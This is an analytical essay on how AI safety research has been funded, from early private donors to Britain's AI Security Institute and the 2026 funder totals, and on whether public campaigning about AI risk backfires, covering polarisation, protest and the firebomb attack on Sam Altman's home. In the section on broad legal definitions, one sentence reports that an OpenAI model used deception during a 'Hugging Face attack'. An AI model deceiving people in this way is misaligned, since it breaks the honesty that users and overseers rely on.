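Private donors paid for AI safety research for more than a decade before many people had heard of the risk. Governments started funding it later, mostly after ChatGPT put AI in the news. So the research started without public concern, although such concern could still have helped it grow.

Early funding depended on awareness among the few people who control large budgets. Their awareness can rise while public awareness stays close to zero, since a billionaire or a prime minister can learn about the risks from a single book or private meeting.

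| Date | Money | Public attention at the time | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s | Small gifts from technology investors | Almost none | Researchers' essays and personal contact |
| 2015 | $10 million from Elon Musk | Low | A book and a meeting of experts |
| 2017 | $30 million from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | Low | The funder's own research |
| February 2023 | $20 million US programme | High for ChatGPT, low for catastrophe | Experts and a private donor |
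| April 2023 | £100 million from the British government | High for ChatGPT, rising for catastrophe | ChatGPT and economic competition |
| July 2025 | £15 million for the Alignment Project | Moderate | Experts inside government |
| 2026 | More than $1 billion expected from private funders | High by September | Mostly existing donors' plans |

### Donors before ChatGPT

One of the field's oldest organisations, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started in 2000. Its early donors included the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who became worried about AI after reading essays by the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

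The first large gift came after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a private conference for AI researchers, and later that month Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. In July FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. The gift made headlines, so in this case elite money brought public attention rather than resulting from it.

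Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, soon became the largest funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023). It chooses causes partly by how neglected they are, so the public's lack of interest in AI risk was a reason for it to give.

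The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that total spending on AI safety research had reached about $40 million a year by 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord put the 2020 figure at $10 million to $50 million. As late as December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory measured awareness of extinction risk from AI at only 7% among Americans. Public awareness was not a precondition for research on this scale, but the scale was small, roughly what the US National Institutes of Health spent on AIDS in 1984.

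In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for a $20 million programme on safe learning systems that Open Philanthropy partly funded. This was three months after ChatGPT's release and a month before FLI's pause letter. A joint programme with a private donor usually takes many months to arrange, so the two funders probably started planning it before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

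### Why Britain spent £100 million

The British government announced its AI taskforce on 13 March 2023, in an update to its security and foreign policy. FLI published the pause letter later, so the letter can't have been the reason. In December 2022, a group of outside experts who advised the government had sent it a memo urging rapid action on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The group describes the memo in the AI Council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023). The policy update's passage on the taskforce cites ChatGPT and Google's Bard and gives the taskforce the job of advancing Britain's "sovereign capability" in such models, but doesn't mention safety.

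FLI's letter came nine days later and asked, among other things, for public funding of safety research. On 24 April the UK government gave the taskforce its first £100 million. Its press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, mentions safety, partly as a way to give the public and businesses enough trust to use AI. But it says more about economic growth and better public services, and the government planned to spend the money on computing infrastructure and public procurement.

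The taskforce's purpose then changed. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* reports that Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in an April essay that a race towards "God-like" AI could destroy humanity. Two months later the government chose him to lead the taskforce. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its mission was to evaluate the risks of the most capable models. In late October, in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak’s Speech on AI*, Sunak described the whole £100 million as money for AI safety and said it was more than any other country had provided. In November he made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

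So the government committed the money first and later directed it mainly to safety. That change needs a separate explanation, and most of the evidence suggests it came from warnings by experts and company heads.

### What changed the prime minister's mind

Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). He later recalled them telling him that the pace of development had been "surprising even to them", according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In a speech on 12 June 2023, he justified the focus on safety by saying that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about the technology.

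TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a more dramatic account of the May meeting. Two people with knowledge of it said that Sunak surprised the visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration must be the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but the center didn't publish it until 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, since the center had been collecting signatures, in which case he was reacting to a document that the public hadn't read. Or the two sources, speaking more than a year later, may have mixed up two conversations.

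Officials had heard similar warnings in private. James Phillips, a former adviser in Downing Street, wrote in The Spectator's *Mind games* that researchers at technology companies thought they were much closer to superintelligent AI than anyone was saying publicly, and that some were frightened.

Matt Clifford, an investor, helped design the taskforce and represented Sunak in planning the AI safety summit of November 2023. A week after the summit, he explained the government's reasoning to members of Parliament. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records him saying that existing systems had surprised even their creators, that companies were about to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the next ones, and that nobody could say in advance what those would be able to do. He mentioned the public's interest in AI as background but didn't name public pressure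 as a reason.

Sunak has since become an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and Clifford has joined Anthropic, a move that openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* criticises. Sunak's advisory roles are a reason for some caution about his recent recollections, though Clifford gave his evidence before taking the job. Politicians would also rather say that they listened to experts than that they gave in to a panic.

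### The case that the public mattered in Britain

At least one journalist at the time linked the government's change of tone to public alarm. According to Hayward (2023), in *Is the government’s approach to AI hardening?*, the government had started briefing that it would harden its approach as some scientists issued apocalyptic warnings "and people panicked about ChatGPT". But Hayward left open whether the approach had really hardened.

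The strongest evidence for the public's influence comes from a meeting that seems to have changed little. *Matt Clifford* (Clarke, 2025) describes how an OpenAI board member showed Clifford an unreleased chatbot in the summer of 2022. Clifford then arranged for Sunak to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sunak was impressed but, according to several sources, did not immediately understand the implications, and he was caught off guard when ChatGPT started a worldwide conversation that autumn. If elite awareness had been enough, Sunak should have acted after the demonstration.

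However, Sunak became prime minister only in late October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's release, so he had little time to act on the demonstration. The conversation that surprised him was also mainly about AI's power to transform economies, which fits the taskforce's original purpose of building national capability better than its later focus on catastrophic risk. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment for humanity", which suggests both surprise and fear of falling behind.

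A more cynical explanation also involves voters. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at UK’s AI Summit* reports that people in Britain saw the push for AI regulation as image-building for Rishi Sunak, a deeply unpopular prime minister who had to call an election by January 2025. If so, AI was an odd choice, because, as the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* points out, it is hard to capture the public's imagination with technology without seeming out of touch. Sunak later told Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that he wished he had "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming".

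On balance, ChatGPT and economic competition best explain why the government provided the £100 million, and expert warnings best explain why the money went to safety. Public attention to ChatGPT probably made the subject more urgent for ministers. There is no good evidence that public concern about catastrophe, or any organised campaign, contributed much to either decision.

The sum was also small enough for a prime minister to approve without much argument. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that it was "not a lot of money" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He compared £100 million over five years with a public research budget of about £7 billion a year. That is £20 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of the budget.

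### From one researcher to an institute

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department that housed the taskforce employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that eleven weeks later its team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. Some of the team had come from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, both of which Open Philanthropy had funded. Paul Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and had worked at OpenAI when it received the $30 million.

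Byline Times presents these links as a possible conflict of interest, and they probably did make the taskforce more receptive to the donors' view of which risks mattered. They also explain how the taskforce could hire so quickly. Medical campaigns brought in the most money when scientists were ready to use it, and private donors had funded AI safety researchers for years, so the taskforce had researchers ready to hire.

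The institute now has about 100 employees and tests leading models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. TIME reported its public funding as £100 million in January 2025, and The New York Times reported £360 million in May 2026. The increase therefore seems to have come under Britain's Labour government, which still hasn't introduced the AI bill it promised in 2024.

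The American institute, which started at the same time, had about a tenth of the British one's budget, according to TIME. ChatGPT and the open letters were news in both countries, so public attention is a poor explanation for the difference. A prime minister with a personal interest in the subject is a better one. The American body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year. (The gap with £360 million may be smaller than it looks, because the British figure seems to cover several years.)

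In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers working to make AI systems behave as intended. The fund began with £15 million and has grown to more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, so the public pays only part of the cost.

### Research money in American budgets and bills

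The US government has also begun to pay for safety research directly. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a programme on how to understand, control and strengthen AI systems. The result is AI Forge, which NSF runs with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its second round offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million. The administration proposed this research more than a year before public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026. It did so while opposing most AI regulation, which suggests that, as with acid rain and climate change, politicians who resist rules can still support research.

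The three main frontier AI bills of December 2026 are mostly about regulation. Each would create a regulator that might pay for some AI safety research, such as work on better tests of advanced models. But Congress provides money through separate spending laws, so passing one of these bills would not guarantee a research budget.

### Who pays in 2026

Private funders now spend far more than governments. The best recent figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which combines public grant lists, funders' statements and some private communication. Many of its numbers for 2026 are expectations or targets.

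| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |
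| Sum | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

The apparent tripling overstates the increase. Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. By the autumn, its public database listed about $287 million in relevant grants for 2026. Three large grants missing from the database, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, bring the total to about $527 million. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants related to AI risks, but it had not published a list of them by November. Longview has removed the page that gave its $200 million target.

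The rows also overlap, and they include policy work, training and media as well as research. A cautious estimate is that private funders gave around half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025 and will probably give more than $1 billion in 2026, with only part of each sum going to research.

These totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Companies rarely publish those figures, and their promises are not a reliable guide to what they spend. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible for this research less than a year later, and people familiar with the work told *Fortune* that the team never received that share. In October 2023 the largest developers started an industry fund with more than $10 million, but it had announced no new grants in 2026 and appeared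 to be winding down. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed to provide computing power over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. NVIDIA valued this at $250 million, presumably based on its own prices.

### Did public attention make the budgets larger?

Some large-scale government funding has come when AI was in the news, but not all of it. Britain's institute followed ChatGPT and has no earlier equivalent. But Lawrence also told the Lords that the government had put £30 million into a research hub on trustworthy autonomous systems a few years earlier, when far fewer people were paying attention. DARPA began a programme on explaining AI decisions in 2017.

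Public attention and technical progress also rose together. ChatGPT showed voters and officials on the same day what AI could do, so timing can't be used to separate the effect of public attention on funding from that of technical progress. Delays make the effect of public attention even harder to identify. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which covers 323 dated events between 2005 and June 2026, found that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. If public attention also takes years to affect budgets, its main effect may not have appeared yet.

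Private giving is a somewhat better test, because public worry about AI should produce new donors. An earlier 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that AI's growing prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from people new to the cause. Much of the later growth also came from established donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn had long funded, recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice the top of its own estimate. Moskovitz, who had joined as a second donor, provided $29 million of that.

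The surge of attention in September 2026 hasn't clearly changed this. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million to AI safety six days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. But Manifund notes that Beckers's foundation had supported safety groups since 2023, and he is unlikely to have planned such a large fund in six days. NVIDIA's commitment came a month later, so the surge could have influenced it, but there is no direct evidence of this.

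The OpenAI Foundation's money is the strongest candidate for funding that outside pressure helped secure. The foundation got its current stake in OpenAI through a restructuring in 2025, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve. Charities, former employees and others had campaigned against an earlier plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. They were mostly concerned with who should control OpenAI and benefit from its wealth, so any effect on safety research was a by-product. The money also depends on OpenAI's commercial success.

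AI safety has nothing like the mass giving that paid for the first polio vaccine. The Long-Term Future Fund, which took donations from individuals, gave away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only about $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional problems, so the fall doesn't show that donors lost interest, but public concern evidently hadn't made the fund large. FLI, which distributed Musk's money to researchers in 2015, has paused its PhD fellowships, and its one open programme pays people to make online content about AI risk. This may make sense for an organisation that mainly wants new laws, but young researchers have one fewer place to apply.

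## Can campaigning about AI risk set back its own aims?

Some people who want AI made safe worry that public campaigns could make the problem worse by encouraging companies to build AI faster, making the issue partisan, or frightening voters into supporting bad laws. The first worry has the most direct evidence, because fear of AI has already helped to start AI companies. The worry about bad laws rests mostly on analogies with nuclear power and GM crops. Evidence on polarisation, lost credibility and disruptive protest comes partly from AI and partly from other movements, especially the climate movement.

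### Warnings that encouraged people to build AI

The New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money* describes how Demis Hassabis went to a cocktail party at Peter Thiel's home in 2010 while trying to start the AI company DeepMind. Thiel already gave money to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and became an early investor in DeepMind. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AI, had done more than anyone to speed it up. Altman may have been partly teasing, but he gave specific examples, saying that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

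Emails from OpenAI's founders support this account. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping people from building AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December, and two months later Musk warned colleagues that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year, according to emails published by OpenAI. Longview Investigations' *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* points out that Musk was funding OpenAI in 2017 when he urged American governors to regulate AI before it was too late. Former OpenAI employees who had their own worries about safety founded Anthropic in 2021.

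Musk has since told The Economist that co-founding OpenAI unintentionally accelerated the AI race and led to Anthropic, according to *Elon Musk Says Co-Founding OpenAI Unintentionally Accelerated the AI Race*. He now owns a rival company and has fought OpenAI in court, so he has reasons to criticise it. It is also unclear how much the warnings sped up the industry. Google had the money and researchers to build advanced AI anyway, though it might have released products more slowly without competition.

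Hardly any of these events involved public campaigning. The founders read essays, went to parties and exchanged private emails at a time when few voters had heard of the risk. The history therefore counts at least as much against quietly persuading powerful people as against public campaigns. A worried billionaire can start an AI company, which an ordinary voter can't do.

There is less evidence that today's public warnings attract investors. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion the day after critics accused it of recklessness, which suggests only that the warning didn't scare many investors away. The effect on governments is a more serious concern. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes an OpenAI scientist who compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could make governments tolerate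 catastrophic risks. But governments also want AI for its economic and military value, so they would probably compete over it even without warnings about extinction.

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, blames the companies for the race. He argued in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This is a plausible reply for campaigns that seek binding rules, but a campaign that only warns of the danger leaves each developer free to conclude that it should build the technology first.

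### Could AI become as partisan as climate change?

In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Robert Brulle and colleagues found that politicians' statements and votes had the most influence on Americans' concern about the climate from 2002 to 2010. Campaigners may have contributed to the split, since the best known of them was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president. But conservative groups and fossil fuel companies were also paying to spread doubt about the science.

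A partisan issue can still produce laws, but they are vulnerable to repeal. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes, and Republicans repealed much of it in 2025. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that AI safety campaigners must avoid this kind of polarisation "at all costs".

In 2026, most Democrats and most Republicans in the US thought AI was developing too quickly and wanted more regulation, though the majorities were larger among Democrats. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. *Governing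 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzed 14,239 survey observations and found that how risky people thought AI was predicted their regulatory preferences much better than their left-right position did.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think keeping AI under human control is highly important, with little difference between the parties. The parties differ more over what the government should put first, with Republicans caring more about competing with China and Democrats more about the environment. In a Politico poll described in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but people were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. So a campaign for a pause is more likely to divide the parties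 than one for human control.

Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead on 22 September, a week after another poll had found Republicans slightly ahead.

There are some signs of a political split, however. YouGov found that worry about AI ending humanity rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, treated the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation as hysteria and stressed how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. If Brulle and colleagues' finding also applies to AI, politicians matter more than public opinion or media coverage. Democrats now lead the three strongest AI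 bills in Congress, and only one of the bills has a Republican sponsor.

Harm to children may be the issue most likely to keep both parties involved. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies, which wants states to be free to regulate AI. They asked whether a position on AI would make people more or less likely to vote for a congressional candidate, and randomly varied the position and the candidate's party. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are bad at predicting their own votes, but the random assignment still allows a fair comparison between positions.

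### Laws that block useful technology

Campaigns against nuclear power and GM crops won restrictions that may have caused deaths. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. Golden Rice, a GM crop developed to prevent vitamin A deficiency in children, took about two decades to get approval for farming in the Philippines, partly because of technical problems. A court there halted farming of the crop in 2024 after Greenpeace and local groups sued.

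An AI law might similarly delay a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. Whether such a law is worth having depends on how much danger it removes. Suppose it delays new medicines by a year, which leads to 500,000 deaths, and lowers the chance of an accident that kills all 8 billion people by one in 10,000. It saves 800,000 lives on average, so it is worth the delay. If it lowers the chance by only one in 100,000, it saves 80,000 on average and does far more harm than good. Two people who agree about the value of medicine can therefore disagree about the law if they estimate the reduction in risk differently. The analogy with nuclear power can't settle their disagreement, because a reactor accident could not kill everyone.

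A law can also impose burdens without reducing the danger. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, worries mainly about this. He told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the situation, citing the dispute over data centres' water use. New York has already paused new hyperscale data centres after weakening its law on dangerous models. Safety groups didn't cause this, but it shows what legislators may choose when the public is angry about AI in general.

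Broad definitions could also cause problems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover systems that can deceive people, and an OpenAI model used deception during the Hugging Face attack, so the ban might cover models similar to those already in use. But the bill is unlikely to pass soon. The frontier AI laws in California and New York mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and there is no good evidence that either law has kept a useful product from the public.

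### Late disasters and fading attention

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. OpenAI released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode as a false alarm. Campaigners who give dates for a catastrophe run a greater risk of losing credibility, as cancer campaigners did when they led people to expect a cure by 1976.

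Astral Codex Ten replies that one failed prediction doesn't prove that all predictions fail. This is logically correct but may not help a campaigner whose audience has stopped listening. Successful campaigns face the same problem, because if a law prevents an accident, the warning looks exaggerated.

The recent history of AI suggests that the damage to credibility is limited. In March 2026, Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) said of the 2023 warnings that "we moved on". Yet six months later Coxon's post caused a much larger wave of attention, even though three years had passed without a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) explained on 10 September that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, there was no public backlash against the technology to help spread his message, but by 2026 there was one.

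Attention may already be fading again, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September. By early October the figures were 46% and 45%. Part of that shift could be chance, and most Americans in the October survey still wanted more regulation (66%, up six points from December 2025).

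### Does disruptive protest cause a backlash?

Experiments often find that people dislike disruptive protesters. Participants usually read a single account of a real or invented protest and then say how they feel about the activists and their cause. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found in 2020 that extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic, reduced support for a movement. The Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for such protests, objects that in real life people hear about a campaign repeatedly and through different media. Someone may also condemn the protesters but become more worried about the issue, and asking only about the protesters would not reveal this.

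Field studies are more favourable. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) compared polls from before and after a wave of protest in 2022 by Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. When a radical group makes a moderate one more popular, researchers call it a positive radical flank effect. But the whole country was exposed to the same news, so the comparison can't rule out other causes for the 3.3-point rise. Ostarek has also co-written a report for the Social Change Lab, which advises campaigners.

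In Germany, Brehm and Gruhl (2024) found that people were 1.2% more likely to report concern about the climate in the two weeks after a protest. According to the Fund's review, this increase was larger than the one after a heatwave or major dry spell, and disruptive protests did not reduce concern in any part of the population.

Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black protest in 1960s America found that non-violent protests increased white support for the Democrats, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided the 1968 election. The Fund's review cites the study's findings on media coverage but leaves out the result on violence.

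None of these studies is about AI, and a radical flank may affect AI campaigning differently. Half of Britons already supported Friends of the Earth, and many could presumably tell it apart from Just Stop Oil. Most Americans haven't heard of PauseAI and could easily confuse it with StopAI, a more radical group. According to Transformer, Anton Leicht wrote in his newsletter that a popular movement exposes serious organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters".

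### StopAI and the attack on Sam Altman's home

Two former PauseAI activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, founded StopAI in 2024 to seek a permanent ban on superintelligence. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says she threw them out because they wanted to break the law. Police had already arrested Reichstadter for chaining OpenAI's office doors shut when he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*. UnHerd (2026) reports that the strike lasted 30 days and won press coverage, but that Anthropic did not respond.

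Other activists have since used similar tactics. In August 2026 about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On 2 December Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of another hunger strike at Anthropic. Pho (2026) writes in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that safety advocates consider the danger urgent, yet few of them are open to drastic measures. Restraint may therefore also hurt their cause, if it makes people doubt that the advocates believe what they say.

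StopAI lost momentum in late 2025. Kirchner, one of its two founders, allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Callers then warned police that he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to shelter in place. Kirchner disappeared. StopAI says it removed both founders that year and remains committed to non-violence. Goldman reported in April 2026 that the group had five co-leaders and was still focused on protests at AI companies' headquarters.

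On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). The article also reports a surge in threats against AI companies and their employees. The week before the firebombing, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and a note under the doormat read "No data centers". As of 14 April, police had not announced a motive (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

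The campaign groups condemned the attack on Altman at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) calls it "despicable and utterly indefensible". The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum over two years, including "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) points out that he had no role in the group and that a moderator had warned him about one ambiguous message. He also asked on StopAI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting there after being told it would.

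PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them desperate people would act alone. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence. One suspect's case can't show who is right, because he encountered frightening claims on the forums and was also told there not to be violent.

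The attack had no visible effect on public support for regulation. The share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed between Annenberg's surveys before and after the attack. A series of attacks, or one by a member of a campaign group, could affect opinion more.

### Organised alarm and quiet expertise

More broadly, Weiss-Blatt argues that the alarm comes from a small, well-funded network. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of organisations and more than $1 billion in donations. Much of the money came from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Weiss-Blatt calls the result "top down" rather than grassroots. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, went further and blamed "propaganda money" for American distrust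 of AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Weiss-Blatt is right about much of the funding. A few donors pay for most of the field, and FLI now pays people to make online content about AI risk. But Sacks's poll is poor evidence that the money changed public opinion. When Ipsos asked much the same question in late 2021, before ChatGPT and nearly all the public campaigning, 78% of respondents in China and 35% in the United States gave a positive answer. The gap already existed, and Americans have since become slightly more positive. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the dangers the donors emphasise.

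Other critics think the same warnings help the industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies avoid regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. This fits what happened in 2023, when company heads signed a statement about extinction that committed them to nothing. The argument is less consistent with events in 2026, when investors and an OpenAI executive paid for millions of dollars of advertising against Alex Bores, who had written a law on catastrophic risks.

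Leicht and Nguyen share many of the campaigners' fears but would leave the work to experts. The guidelines on recombinant DNA and the programme to secure Soviet weapons show that experts can succeed without a movement. But Cathy Rogers, a co-author of the Social Change Lab's report, told Transformer that many technical and policy specialists underestimate how well the public can understand complex subjects. Quiet work can also backfire, because safety researchers who take jobs at AI companies may help them look responsible while they keep building more powerful models. Critics call this "safetywashing".
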